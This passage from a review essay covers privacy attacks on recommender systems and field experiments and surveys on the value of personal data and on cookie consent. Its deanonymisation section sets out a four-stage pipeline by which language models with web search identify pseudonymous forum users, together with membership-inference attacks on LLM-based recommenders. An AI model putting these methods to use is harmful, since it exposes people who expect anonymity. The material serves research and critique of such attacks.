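Recommendations can also reveal users' traits. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, trained software to guess traits from the 20 items recommended to each user. An outside observer who saw only the lists, and knew the traits of most other users, could correctly guess the gender of 71% of people in a film dataset and 57% in a music dataset. A developer with access to the system's internal item vectors did only a little better, at 74% and 62%.

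Zhang and Liu compare their method with other classifiers, but they do not report how accurate it would be to always guess the more common gender. If seven in ten of the film users were men, an observer could be right about 70% of the time without looking at the lists. The outside observer guessed occupation, which had 21 possible answers, correctly only 13% of the time.

### Finding the name behind a pseudonym

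In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) warn that a company could use anonymous forum posts for advertising if it could link them to its customers. They studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then asked a language model with web search to find the person.

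Recall is the share of findable people whom the attacker identifies correctly, and precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right. The model identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and made no guess in almost all the other cases.

recall = 226 / 338 = 67%

precision = 226 / (226 + 25) = 90%

An attacker can usually improve either the accuracy of the guesses or the number of people named by accepting a worse result on the other. For example, guessing only when very confident avoids mistakes but leaves more people unnamed.

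To test larger groups, Lermen and colleagues divided the attack into four stages. Suppose the shopper writes about running under a pseudonym.

- **Extract:** A language model condenses her posts into a short description, with details such as her town, her job and the races she has run.
- **Search:** Software turns the description into a list of numbers, much as a recommender does with products, and picks out the profiles with the most similar lists from a large pool.
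- **Reason:** A language model compares the closest profiles with her description and chooses the likeliest, or none.
- **Calibrate:** Each proposed match receives a confidence score, and the attacker discards those below a chosen level.

Lermen and colleagues used this method to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the confidence level set so that 99% of guesses were right, it found 45% of the people. The search stage alone found 4%, and a version of the 2008 Netflix method found 0.1%. A larger pool made the task only a little harder. With 90% of guesses right, the share of people found fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000.

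The attacker identified people much less often from their opinions about films. In a test on 9,781 Reddit users, it had to match someone's posts in the site's main film community with their posts in smaller ones, using only what they had said about films. With 90% of its matches correct, it identified 8.5% of users. That share was 3% for people who had discussed one film in both places and 48% for those who had discussed ten or more.

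Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, because people who link to their own LinkedIn pages are not trying to hide. They expect recall to be lower for other accounts but argue that a careful attacker would make no more wrong guesses. Precision would still fall, because a smaller share of the guesses would be correct. If the model had correctly named only a tenth as many people and still made 25 mistakes, most of its guesses would have been wrong.

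Precision also depends on how many of the people an attacker looks for are in the pool at all. If that share is π, then

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*)

where *R* is recall, *W* is the share of findable people whom the attacker matches to someone else, and *F* is the share of unfindable people to whom the attacker attaches any name. In the Hacker News test everyone was findable, *R* was 0.67 and *W* was 0.07. Suppose *F* were 0.05. Precision would drop from 90% to 56% if one target in ten were findable, and to 12% if one in a hundred were.

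An attacker can respond by naming people only when more confident of the match. In another Reddit test, Lermen and colleagues estimated that an attacker could still name 9% of findable targets at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 were findable. That estimate is uncertain because it requires the attacker to wrongly name no more than about one unfindable person in a million, and the test included only 5,000 such people, far too few to confirm so low a rate.

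### Attacks on current recommender systems

Many newer recommenders use language models to turn product descriptions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar descriptions close together. Companies often share embeddings with outside providers, and people often assume they are private because nobody can read them. *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) tested whether an attacker with a public catalogue could identify the film or book each embedding represented.

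The attacker runs the catalogue through the same embedding software and looks for the closest match. Beková and Alves score the result by averaging one divided by the rank of the right title, so the score is 1 if the right title always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. In a catalogue of 5,000 films, an attacker who had only the titles scored between 0.69 and 0.88, depending on the software. Rewriting the descriptions to leave out titles, actors and other names cut this to less than 0.1, but an attacker who had plot descriptions from another source still scored between 0.32 and 0.37. The rewritten descriptions also made the recommendations worse.

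Once the attacker can tell which films the embeddings represent, a few known ratings are often enough to identify a customer, as in the Netflix attack. This assumes a serious leak, because the attacker must already have both the customers' ratings and the embeddings. The attacker must also know which embedding software the company uses, although a preliminary test suggested that they could work this out from a short list of candidates.

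Membership inference needs less access. The attacker already knows some or all of a person's history and wants to find out whether the company trained its model on it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks on a person's whole history from attacks on a single interaction. A successful attack on a whole history may show only that the person used the service, but one on a single interaction can reveal more, such as the purchase of a medical product.

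The usual clue that a person's data was used to train a model is that its recommendations resemble that person's history. This clue is unreliable in a recommender because of data externalities. Two runners with similar tastes may get similar recommendations even if the company trained on only one runner's data, and popular products appear in many people's lists regardless. He et al. therefore stress how well an attack performs when it is allowed few false positives. Suppose 100 people in a group of 10,000 are in the training data, and an attack detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It will flag 585 people, but only 90 of them were in the data, so its precision is about 15%.

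Some early attacks also had an easier task than their results suggest. *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tests of these attacks treated every existing customer as a member of the training data and only brand-new customers as non-members. The systems tested gave new customers a list of popular items and everyone else personal recommendations, so the attacker could tell the groups apart without learning anything about the training data. In practice, a non-member may be a long-standing customer who opted out of data collection.

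Chi and colleagues tested recommenders that personalise for everyone, using attributes such as age for people with no history. Their attack obtains two sets of recommendations for the same person, one based on history and attributes, the other on attributes alone. If the first set is closer to the person's history than to the second set, the attack counts them as a member. Chi and colleagues report that the attack outperformed earlier methods and still worked when the recommender used differential privacy, though the added noise gave some protection.

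Some recommender systems now include customers' histories in a language model's prompts, so a record may leak even if the model was never trained on it. In *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, He, Fang and colleagues (2025) designed two attacks to detect whether a prompt includes a particular person's data, and concluded that the threat is realistic. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations raise a related problem.

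### How often it might happen

Success rates in identifying people depend heavily on whom researchers choose to look for. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 artificial interviews around facts about real people who had held public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. The best models, with web search, identified 47–48% of the people. Three models identified between 15% and 28% without searching, from what they had learned in training.

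Wen and Li also tried to identify the people in 1,250 real interviews about the use of AI at work, which the AI company Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. They found 43 matches they could verify, or 3.4%. They used a smaller model for at least part of this work, which makes the result hard to compare with the 48%. The comparison is also difficult because nobody outside Anthropic has the list of names, so Wen and Li may have missed people or accepted some wrong matches. But much of the gap probably comes from how the people were chosen, because everyone in the artificial set had a public profile to find. Wen and Li caution against reading their figures as a rate for the population.

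In another test on the same interviews, Lermen and colleagues identified 9 scientists, by their own judgement of the matches. That is 27% of the 33 they tried to identify, who were chosen because they had talked about their past research, but only 7% of the 125 scientists in the dataset.

Ko and colleagues faced the same problem with older and more ordinary records. They chose 40 search histories from a set that AOL released in 2006 because the searches repeatedly concerned the same places, jobs or interests. A model with web search attributed 10 of the histories to named people, and Ko and colleagues corroborated these matches from public sources. The model also identified one person from 30 ChatGPT conversations that the researchers had selected as relevant to privacy. They say that such cases cannot establish how often people's records are linked in practice.

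Removing names does little to protect people who are already identifiable. Wen and Li used standard software to mask names and similar details in 143 of their artificial interviews, in each of which at least one model had identified the person. After masking, at least one model could still identify the person in 85% of them. Much of the identifying information is in ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and a period of time, which the software is not built to catch.

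Linking can also happen when nobody intends it. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, for example one of named customers' purchases and one of anonymous reviews, with exactly one person in both. They then asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70–80% of cases, depending on the kind of data, and GPT-5 in 0–25%. Each table had only ten rows, so the rates would probably differ in a real customer database, but the result suggests that a shop's analyst could re-identify a reviewer by accident.

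Lermen and colleagues spent between $1 and $4 on each profile in their web search tests, for work that they estimate could take a skilled investigator hours. At that price, an attacker can afford to try thousands of people and keep only the high-confidence matches. These laboratory tests do not show how many attackers or companies have done so.

Much everyday personalisation does not require re-identification, because the company already knows whose records it holds. Re-identification matters more when a company publishes, sells or shares records on the grounds that they no longer contain names. Someone who buys such records and traces them back to people has little reason to tell those people.

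## Field experiments on the value of personal data and who gains from it

The clearest way to measure the effect of personal data in a working service is a field experiment. The company randomly divides its customers into two groups and treats them differently in only one respect, so any later difference in clicks or spending beyond what chance would produce must come from that change. When randomising isn't possible, researchers compare people or businesses before and after an event such as a new law.

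Most of these studies measure what platforms and sellers gain from personal data. Fewer measure whether the people who buy end up better off.

### Removing personal data from Alibaba's home page

Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping app, shows its users a panel of recommended products. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested on 555,800 customers what would happen if a law stopped Alibaba from personalising those recommendations. For half of the customers, the software kept using their demographic details and past browsing, clicks and purchases, according to USC Marshall's summary of the study, *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023). For the other half, it used only data about products and sellers.

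The detailed results below come from CKGSB (2024), the Chinese business school where Sun is a professor.

| Outcome | Change without personal data |
|---|---|
| Range of products recommended | From 4 million to about 280,000 |
| Click-through rate | −75.3% |
| Page views | −33.6% |
| Number of purchases | −86% |
| Value of purchases | −81.1% |
| Value of purchases from small and medium-sized sellers | −90% |
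| Value of purchases from leading sellers | −79% |

Without personal data, the top 1,000 products filled 90% of the recommended slots, so the panel became mostly a list of bestsellers. The number of purchases fell by more than their total value, so the average purchase was about 35% larger. Small and medium-sized sellers kept 10% of their sales and leading sellers kept 21%, so the smaller sellers' sales fell by about half relative to those of the leading sellers.

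Browsing and purchases fell most among women, newer customers and people in smaller cities and towns. The result for newer customers is surprising, because Alibaba has shorter histories for them. Perhaps established customers already know which shops they like and depend less on the home page.

### Why the 81% is a poor guide to what the data is worth

The 81% appears to cover purchases made through the home page panel, only one of the ways to buy on Taobao. Luohan Academy, a research institute that Alibaba set up, describes an earlier version of the analysis that covered more than 620,000 users and had very similar results. The academy also reports that customers searched significantly more when the recommendations got worse. A shopper who no longer sees running shoes on the home page can still search for them.

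If the panel normally accounts for 30% of what a customer spends on the site, an 81% fall in those purchases would cut her total spending there by 24%. If she then bought half of the missing products through search, the cut would be 12%. She might also buy some of the rest from another shop, which would be a lost sale for Alibaba but not for the economy.

Alibaba also removed personal data from software designed to use it, without adapting the software to work well on other information. Under a permanent ban, its engineers could base recommendations on the product a customer is looking at, or ask customers to choose some interests.

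An experiment at another Chinese technology company suggests how much such adaptation can matter. Lei, Chen and Sen (2023), in *The Value of External Data for Digital Platforms*, studied a web browser app that suggests searches as people type. The company ranked its own suggestions together with some from a leading search engine. For 108 days, it withheld the search engine's suggestions from a random subset of more than 2.3 million users. Clicks on suggestions fell by 8.1–9% in the first two or three weeks, but by only 3.6–4.5% in the last three or four. The loss also shrank among new users, so the recovery was not just due to people getting used to worse suggestions. Lei and colleagues think that the company's own system improved once it stopped relying on the search engine. The withheld data was not personal, so the size of the recovery may not carry over to Alibaba, but a short experiment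 there would miss any such recovery.

Other long-term effects could make the loss larger. Nearly all of Alibaba's customers were outside the test and still saw personal recommendations, so small sellers could stay in business. If a ban applied to everyone, some small sellers might close or leave the site, and customers who found the home page dull might stop opening the app. The loss from a ban could therefore be larger or smaller than 81%.

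The test also removed all personal data at once, while many privacy rules would only reduce it. Lei and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker, who found no change in clicks on search results when companies such as Yahoo and Microsoft cut the time they kept individual records to 90 days. At Meta, extending people's usable histories to more than a year raised clicks on advertisements by 1%. The services differ, but the comparison suggests that a company's first few records about a person are worth far more than later ones.

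### Advertising without tracking

Meta chooses advertisements partly from off-site data, which is information about what people do on other companies' websites and apps. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2025) measured how much this data helps advertisers. Their experiment covered more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. Within each campaign, they estimated how well the advertisements worked with Meta's usual delivery and how well they would work if Meta could not use off-site data to decide who saw them.

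Wernerfelt and colleagues measured the cost of an incremental customer, meaning someone who would not have bought without the advertisement. The median was $38.16 with off-site data. Without that data, it would rise by 31% to $49.93, assuming the median loss of effectiveness. A business that spends $10,000 would then gain about 200 customers instead of 262. Small advertisers would lose disproportionately, as small sellers did at Alibaba. The 31% increase is much smaller than the percentage change in the Alibaba experiment, partly because Meta would still have data on what people did on Facebook and Instagram.

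These figures show what an advertiser gains from the data under current conditions, but not what would happen to advertisers as a group if they all lost it. Prices in Meta's auctions depend on what rivals bid, and bids might fall if all advertisements became less effective. Also, when one shoe shop gains a customer, another may lose one. In *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*, Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti (2026) make this objection to most research on advertisers. They accept that targeting can match buyers with sellers more efficiently, but argue that it also makes sellers compete harder for the same people, which lets the platforms keep much of the gain.

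Meta has also begun to use off-site data for purposes other than advertising, personalising feeds and the answers of its AI tools, according to EMARKETER's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds and train AI*. An experiment on the cost of winning customers does not measure the value of those uses.

Estimates of how much cookies raise advertising prices vary widely. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, studied Americans who had used the advertising industry's opt-out from behavioural advertising. Advertisements shown to these people sold for 52% less than comparable ones shown to people who had not opted out, which means that tracking more than doubled the price. Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019), in *Online Tracking and Publishers’ Revenues*, estimated that a US media company earned only about 4% more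 from an advertisement when the user's cookie was available.

University researchers produced both estimates, so the gap is not explained by one having industry authors and the other academic ones. The studies covered different sellers of advertising space and different people. Very few Americans had opted out, and they may have differed from other users in ways the data did not record. Neither study assigned cookies at random. In both studies, advertisers could also spend their money on people they could still track. If nobody could be tracked, some of that money might return to the advertisements that had lost value.

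Results also depend on how researchers measure an advertisement's success. Moradi and colleagues cite Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker, who found that after the European Union restricted the use of behavioural data, advertisements became 65% less effective at changing people's stated intention to buy. This is a fall in the advertisements' effect, not in sales, so an advertisement that had raised the share of people intending to buy by three percentage points would now raise it by about one. The Dutch public broadcaster Ster, by contrast, reported no significant difference in clicks or conversions after it removed cookies, though it had some interest in showing that its own change worked.

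### Apple's tracking prompt

Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask for permission before they track people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refuse, so researchers can use the change to study what happens when companies lose data. Apple introduced the prompt for everyone at about the same time, so there are no randomised groups to compare, and researchers have to compare businesses or places that the change affected to different degrees.

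Guy Aridor and colleagues studied online shops. Moradi and colleagues report that click-through rates in that study fell by 37% for advertisers that depended more on Facebook. The French competition authority cited the same study in a March 2025 decision about Apple, saying that the companies most dependent on Meta had lost 39.4% of their revenue.

Aridor and colleagues describe the 39.4% loss as growth that the companies missed, not as a fall from their earlier revenue. For example, if a shop with sales of 100 would have grown to 180 without the prompt, a 39.4% loss would leave it at 109, which is still more than before. The result applies only to some smaller firms that relied heavily on Meta. Other firms moved their advertising to different platforms and did not lose revenue.

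Moradi and colleagues add that the loss might even benefit consumers if the shops that lost sales were selling poor products at high prices. They do not show that this was the case, which would require assessing the quality and prices of those shops' products.

Restrictions on tracking can also distort the data that researchers use to study their effects. Samuel Goldberg, Garrett Johnson and Scott Shriver examined 1,084 online firms and found that the GDPR reduced recorded page views by 11.1% and recorded revenue by 13.3%. Part of this drop may be real, but part may come from visitors who refused tracking and continued to browse and buy without being recorded.

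Advertising also pays for free apps and websites, so a loss of revenue could hurt people who never click on an advertisement. Here too the evidence conflicts. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) estimated that the GDPR led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave. In slides for an FTC conference in 2024, Schnadower Mustri and colleagues cite two studies that found much less harm. One found that Apple's prompt had a negligible and temporary effect on the availability and quality of iPhone apps, and the other found that the GDPR had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of content on European news sites. The app studies may differ because Apple's prompt restricts one practice, whereas the GDPR imposes duties on any app that handles personal data, including apps without advertising.

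### Personalised prices at ZipRecruiter

In the studies so far, companies used personal data to decide what to show people. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested using it to set prices at ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay to advertise jobs. In a first experiment, the company charged new customers different prices at random, which showed how demand varied with the price and with what each customer had told the company about itself. Dubé and Misra used the results to calculate the most profitable single price and the most profitable personalised prices, then checked their predictions in a second experiment.

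The table indexes profit and consumer surplus to 100 at ZipRecruiter's original price. Its figures are calculated from the percentages in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*.

| Pricing | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Original single price | 100 | 100 |
| Most profitable single price | 155 | About 69 |
| Personalised prices | 186 | 53 |

Personalised prices raise ZipRecruiter's profit by 19% and lower consumer surplus by 23% compared with the most profitable single price. Compared with ZipRecruiter's original price, consumer surplus falls by 47%, but about two-thirds of that loss comes from raising the single price to its most profitable level. A ban on personalised prices would not have prevented that part of the loss, because ZipRecruiter needed only a pricing experiment to discover that it could profitably charge everyone more.

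More than 60% of customers would nevertheless pay less under personalised prices than under the most profitable single price. Customers can still lose as a group because those who pay more lose a larger amount each. For example, if six customers save $20 each and four pay $60 more each, the group loses $120. Dubé and Misra point out that total welfare can increase if gains for people who start with less count for more. People could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment, depending on whether they care about the group's total or about the customers who start with less.

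The profit and surplus figures are predictions from a model of demand. ZipRecruiter also had enough market power to raise its price a great deal, and its customers were businesses. The effect on households that buy groceries or clothes in a more competitive market could differ in size or even in direction, since personalised prices can help or hurt buyers in economic models.

### The sellers and prices behind targeted advertisements

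A click shows that an advertisement interested someone, but a better offer may have been available elsewhere. In *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2022) compared the products in people's advertisements with the alternatives.

They asked 487 Americans to visit websites on their own computers and copy the links from the advertisements they saw. The links led to 1,169 usable products. For each one, research assistants searched Google for a competing product and recorded the price and the seller. At least about a week later, the participants rated three kinds of product without knowing where each came from: those in their own advertisements, the competing products, and products from other participants' advertisements.

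Participants found the products in their own advertisements more relevant than those chosen for other people, but about as relevant as the competing products from the search. Knowing only what type of product someone wanted seems to have worked as well as the targeting. None of the three groups of products appealed to participants much, and on average they disagreed with statements that they would buy the products.

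The advertisements led to smaller, less familiar sellers, whose websites typically had about one-seventh as many visits as those in the search results. This could help new businesses find customers. But more of the advertised sellers had the lowest grade, F, from the Better Business Bureau, a US organisation that rates how companies handle complaints. Their average score on a consumer review site was also slightly lower (3.41 stars compared with 3.53).

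Competing products from the search cost about 10% less on average, though they may have differed in quality. Comparing identical products is fairer, and Schnadower Mustri and colleagues could do this for 609 of the advertisements. The advertised price was 7.75% below the average price on the first page of search results and 7.9% above the lowest price there. The abstract's claim that targeted advertisements are more likely to have higher prices for identical products therefore holds only for a shopper who finds the cheapest offer. Someone who picked a search result at random would, on average, have paid more than the advertised price.

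The design cannot separate the effect of targeting from the effect of advertising in general. The "random" products were also from targeted advertisements that other people had seen. A website that chose advertisements by the subject of the page, without data about the reader, might attract the same poorly rated sellers. The targeting may also have been weaker than usual, because 385 of the 487 participants had used at least one privacy tool, such as an ad blocker or an opt-out.

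A year later, Schnadower Mustri and colleagues repeated the study with 490 people. They report that search results again left people better off than targeted advertisements, according to a model based on participants' ratings and the prices. This time, the advertisements' advantage in relevance over random products disappeared once the researchers accounted for what participants had already searched for, possibly because many of the advertisements showed people things they were already looking for. Both studies covered only display advertisements on websites, so the results may not apply to social media or phones.

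### Tracking limits and financial fraud

Criminals can also use personal data, for example to find people in debt who might respond to a fake offer of relief. In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, Bo Bian, Michaela Pagel, Devesh Raval and Huan Tang used Apple's prompt to study whether less tracking means less fraud. The prompt had more effect in neighbourhoods where more people owned iPhones. After April 2021, complaints about financial fraud fell in those neighbourhoods relative to others, as would be expected if tracking contributes to fraud.

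This is evidence of a benefit that studies of clicks and sales would miss, but the link between tracking and fraud is indirect. Bian and colleagues compared neighbourhoods and did not know whether the people who complained had been tracked. iPhone owners tend to be richer than other phone users, and other changes in 2021, such as the end of some pandemic relief, may have affected fraud differently in rich and poor areas. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of fraud because many victims never file one. The researchers could not tell which company's data a fraudster had used, or whether he had bought it, stolen it or simply targeted an advertisement.

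### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which outcome is measured. Sun and colleagues count a fall in browsing and purchases as a loss, but an experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, shows why this can be misleading. Researchers paid some participants to switch off personalisation for four weeks and others to stop using the app. According to *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), people who had switched off personalisation used Douyin less afterwards, liked it less and reported working or studying more efficiently. Those who had stopped using the app went back to their old habits and reported worse mental health. Opinion polarisation did not change in either group.

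The drop in Douyin use would count as harm by the standards of the Alibaba experiment, though the users reported a benefit. They were judging their own efficiency and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Buying a product is also better evidence of wanting it than watching a video is. Still, some of the lost Alibaba sales may have been impulse purchases that customers were happy to do without, and the sales figures don't show which ones.

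The results for small businesses also depend on which outcome is measured. Sales data from Alibaba, Meta and the online shops in Aridor's study all suggest that small sellers benefit most from personal data. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues also found that targeted advertisements favour smaller sellers, but that those sellers had more bad ratings. These findings are compatible, but it is not known how many of the sales that small businesses would lose without personal data are ones that customers would later regret.

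Change over time explains less of the disagreement, because few studies lasted long enough to show a trend. The clearest trend is in the search-suggestion experiment, where the effect halved in about three months. Studies of laws and of Apple's prompt can follow a market for years, but the longer they run, the harder it is to rule out other causes.

The researchers' employers and interests matter mainly through their influence on what the studies measure. Three of the Alibaba study's five authors worked for Alibaba, and two of the Meta study's four authors worked for Meta when they wrote the first version, according to BFI's *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (2022). Both studies focus on what businesses lose when data is restricted. The sceptical research also comes from a small group of researchers. Acquisti co-authored the 4% estimate, both studies of targeted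 advertisements and the 2026 review, which concludes that there are economic grounds for regulation.

There is no sign that either side reported its results falsely. But only a platform can switch off personal data for a random half of its customers, and it decides which results outsiders may study. Alibaba could have learned more about its customers' interests by also comparing what the two groups paid for similar products and how many of their purchases they returned.

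## Surveys and choice experiments on whether people agree to the use of their data

Field experiments measure what changes when a company uses personal data, but they don't show whether people agreed to that use. A company's usual evidence of agreement is a click on a consent banner, the notice that offers website visitors a choice about cookies. Someone who clicks "accept" may want personalised advertisements, may just want to read the page underneath, or may believe that the site won't work otherwise.

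The acceptance rate depends on which visitors are counted. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a study in which 68% of visitors ignored or closed the cookie banner, 25.4% accepted all cookies and 5.3% rejected them all. The website could accurately report an acceptance rate of 25% among all visitors, or 83% among those who either accepted or rejected all cookies.

### The privacy paradox

Many people say they care about privacy and then readily give their data away, a pattern known as the privacy paradox. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports that, among 563 American internet users, those who said they valued privacy highly were only 7 percentage points more likely than others to reject all cookies.

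Several explanations could account for why people say they value privacy but still agree to share their data. They may value privacy less than they say, in which case their clicks are a better guide to their preferences than their survey answers. They may not know what companies do with the data. They may have concluded that refusing is pointless, or the design of the choice may push them towards sharing. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right by counting acceptances, because all four lead people to accept.

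Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, surveyed visitors to a German shopping website about its cookie banner. Of 61 people who had clicked on it, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them, 16 because they thought the site would not work otherwise, 13 out of habit and 11 to protect their privacy (they could give several reasons). Of 94 people asked what would happen if they declined cookies, 28 expected to lose access to the site and 12 expected it to behave as if they had accepted. These answers fit ignorance and resignation better than a considered wish to share data. But only 110 people took part in the survey, about 0.4% of those who could have, so the proportions are rough.

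Surveys also tend to record how much people think they understand. Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2024), in *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, cite a 2018 European Commission survey in which 44% of EU consumers said they knew about personalised pricing and understood how it works. A similar share believed it brought them discounts, but the survey did not establish whether they were right.

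### How banner design changes the answer

Experiments that randomly assign consent banners can show how much the design affects whether people agree. Utz and colleagues ran three on the same German website, with 82,890 visitors in total. One comparison used a banner with a tick-box for each category of cookies. About 30% of people on phones and 10% of people on computers accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% when they were empty. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 84% accepted with ticked boxes and 0.2% with empty ones.

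Most people submitted whatever the website had preset. Pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent under European law, but *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) found them in the banners of 56% of the 680 popular UK websites it examined.

Nouwens and colleagues also tested a common dark pattern, meaning a design that steers people towards the choice the company prefers. They gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that displayed consent banners as they browsed. When the first page had no "reject all" button, so that refusing took extra clicks, consent rose by 22–23 percentage points. Listing individual purposes or companies on the first page lowered consent by 8–20 points.

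Farronato and colleagues ran a larger test with a similar extension, which passed each choice on to the website when it could. The table shows what people did during a week of ordinary browsing, except for the few who accepted only some cookies. Its figures combine the results for the neutral banner with the estimated effect of each change.

| Banner | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed the banner |
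|---|---|---|---|
| All options shown, none emphasised | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Accept all" listed first | 65% | 14% | 18% |
| "Accept all" listed first, other options greyed out | 64% | 12% | 20% |
| "Reject all" moved to a settings page | 66% | 5% | 24% |
| "Accept all" moved to a settings page | 18% | 23% | 52% |

The order and colour of the buttons made little difference. *Senseful Consense* cites an audit of the 500 most popular German websites, which found that 86% of those with a reject option used visual nudges. If the American results apply in Germany, those nudges matter much less than hiding a button would.

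Hiding the "reject all" option cut rejections by about two-thirds but raised full acceptance by only 5 percentage points, far less than in the earlier study. The 40 people in the earlier study were mostly students or graduates, and the researchers had explained the banners to them and told them to answer according to their preferences. They rejected cookies more often to begin with, so hiding the option could prevent more refusals.

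The last row of the table is evidence against reading the 61% as strong support for tracking. When accepting cookies meant opening the settings page, which took about four extra seconds, most people who would otherwise have accepted did not do so. Most people who would have rejected cookies did not make the equivalent effort either. On an ordinary website, many people seem to have only a weak preference, which a small inconvenience can outweigh.

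### Habit and mistaken beliefs

People who see cookie consent banners every day may stop deciding whether to agree. Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, asked 228 people in the UK to review the look of eight invented news sites, each with a banner. The banners mentioned no benefit from agreeing to tracking, but participants agreed 93.8% of the time. Preselecting "agree", colouring its button or hiding the refusal option made no detectable difference, perhaps because almost everyone agreed anyway.

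The researchers then reversed the designs to favour refusal and tested them on 255 other people. Agreement fell to 53.2%. Preselecting refusal doubled the odds of refusal, and hiding the "agree" option multiplied them by about two and a half. Colour again had no clear effect.

These refusals were not necessarily more deliberate. People misremembered 2.6% of their choices in the first experiment and 15.3% in the second. Some had probably clicked where they expected "agree" to be and refused by accident. A design that favours privacy can therefore reduce data collection without making people's choices better informed. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) argues that habit also makes acceptance rates a less meaningful measure of a design's effect.

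Privacy fatigue may contribute to the habit of accepting automatically, and *Nobody should control the end user* (2025) cites research that links the two. Farronato and colleagues tested this over a week by showing some participants a banner at most once every 10 minutes and others at most once every hour. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, although a week is too short to rule out fatigue that builds up over years.

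Mistaken beliefs are easier to demonstrate. In the same study, 52.2% of participants thought that closing a banner with the "X" meant rejecting cookies, while 21.7% thought it meant accepting them, which is how American websites usually treat it. During ordinary browsing, 14% of people pressed "reject all" on the neutral banner. When Farronato and colleagues also counted people who closed the banner according to what they believed it did, about 30% intended to refuse cookies.

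### Known and unknown risks

Consent banners rarely say how likely it is that something will go wrong. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that matters in an online experiment with 610 people. Participants earned coins worth two cents each. They could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins, or give an AI system some personal data and receive a personalised basket worth 35. Choosing personalisation carried a risk that a seller would later charge them 30 coins more.

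Some participants knew that the risk of a price rise was 30%, which made the personalised basket worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average. Others knew only that the risk was between 10% and 50%. For some, the price rise would come from a leak of demographic data (gender, age and income), and for others from a leak of data about their preferences, such as their patience and attitude to risk. In a comparison group, it would come from a lottery unrelated to their data. That group also handed over demographic data, so any difference reflects the threat of a leak rather than reluctance to share.

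| Cause of the price rise | Chose personalisation, risk known | Chose personalisation, risk unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | About 50% | 56% |
| Leak of preference data | About 50% | 42% |
| Leak of demographic data | About 50% | 34% |

People treated a leak like any other financial risk when they knew the odds. The threat of a leak reduced the use of personalisation by 14 points for preference data and 22 for demographic data when they did not know the odds. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people assume the worst when the odds are vague. At a 50% risk, the personalised basket is worth 35 − 15 = 20 coins, the same as the standard one, so even a slight dislike of leaks would be enough to deter someone.

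The evidence that uncertainty made the difference is weaker than it looks, because each group had only about 100 people and the 14-point effect only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.048). Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have been too small to compare the effects of a leak under known and unknown risk. Their result also conflicts with earlier work by Alessandro Acquisti and Jens Grossklags, who found that people valued their information less when they were unsure who would receive it and why.

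### Hiding data that sets a price

Bó and colleagues studied a more specific threat, in which a seller uses people's answers to set their price. The product was a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning £5. They first collected answers from 804 Americans and built a model to predict how much someone would pay for the ticket. In the main experiment, 302 people answered questions about risk-taking and 301 others rated film genres. Both groups knew that a statistical model would use their answers to set the price.

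Before seeing the price, participants could pay 10p to hide their answers and get a standard price of £1.85. Otherwise, the model set their price at £1.09, £1.85 or £2.09. Hiding saved money only for those who would have been charged £2.09, who could pay 10p to save 24p.

| Result | Risk questions | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to hide their answers | 31.1% | 23.2% |
| Questions with signs of manipulated answers | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
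| Were right not to hide, among those who did not | 67% | 24% |

People who answered the risk questions often saw that their answers affected the price and adjusted them, which lowered their prices. Fewer of those who rated films hid their answers, although they had more reason to, because the model gave them prices about 9p higher on average. They seem to have assumed that their taste in films could not affect the price of a lottery ticket.

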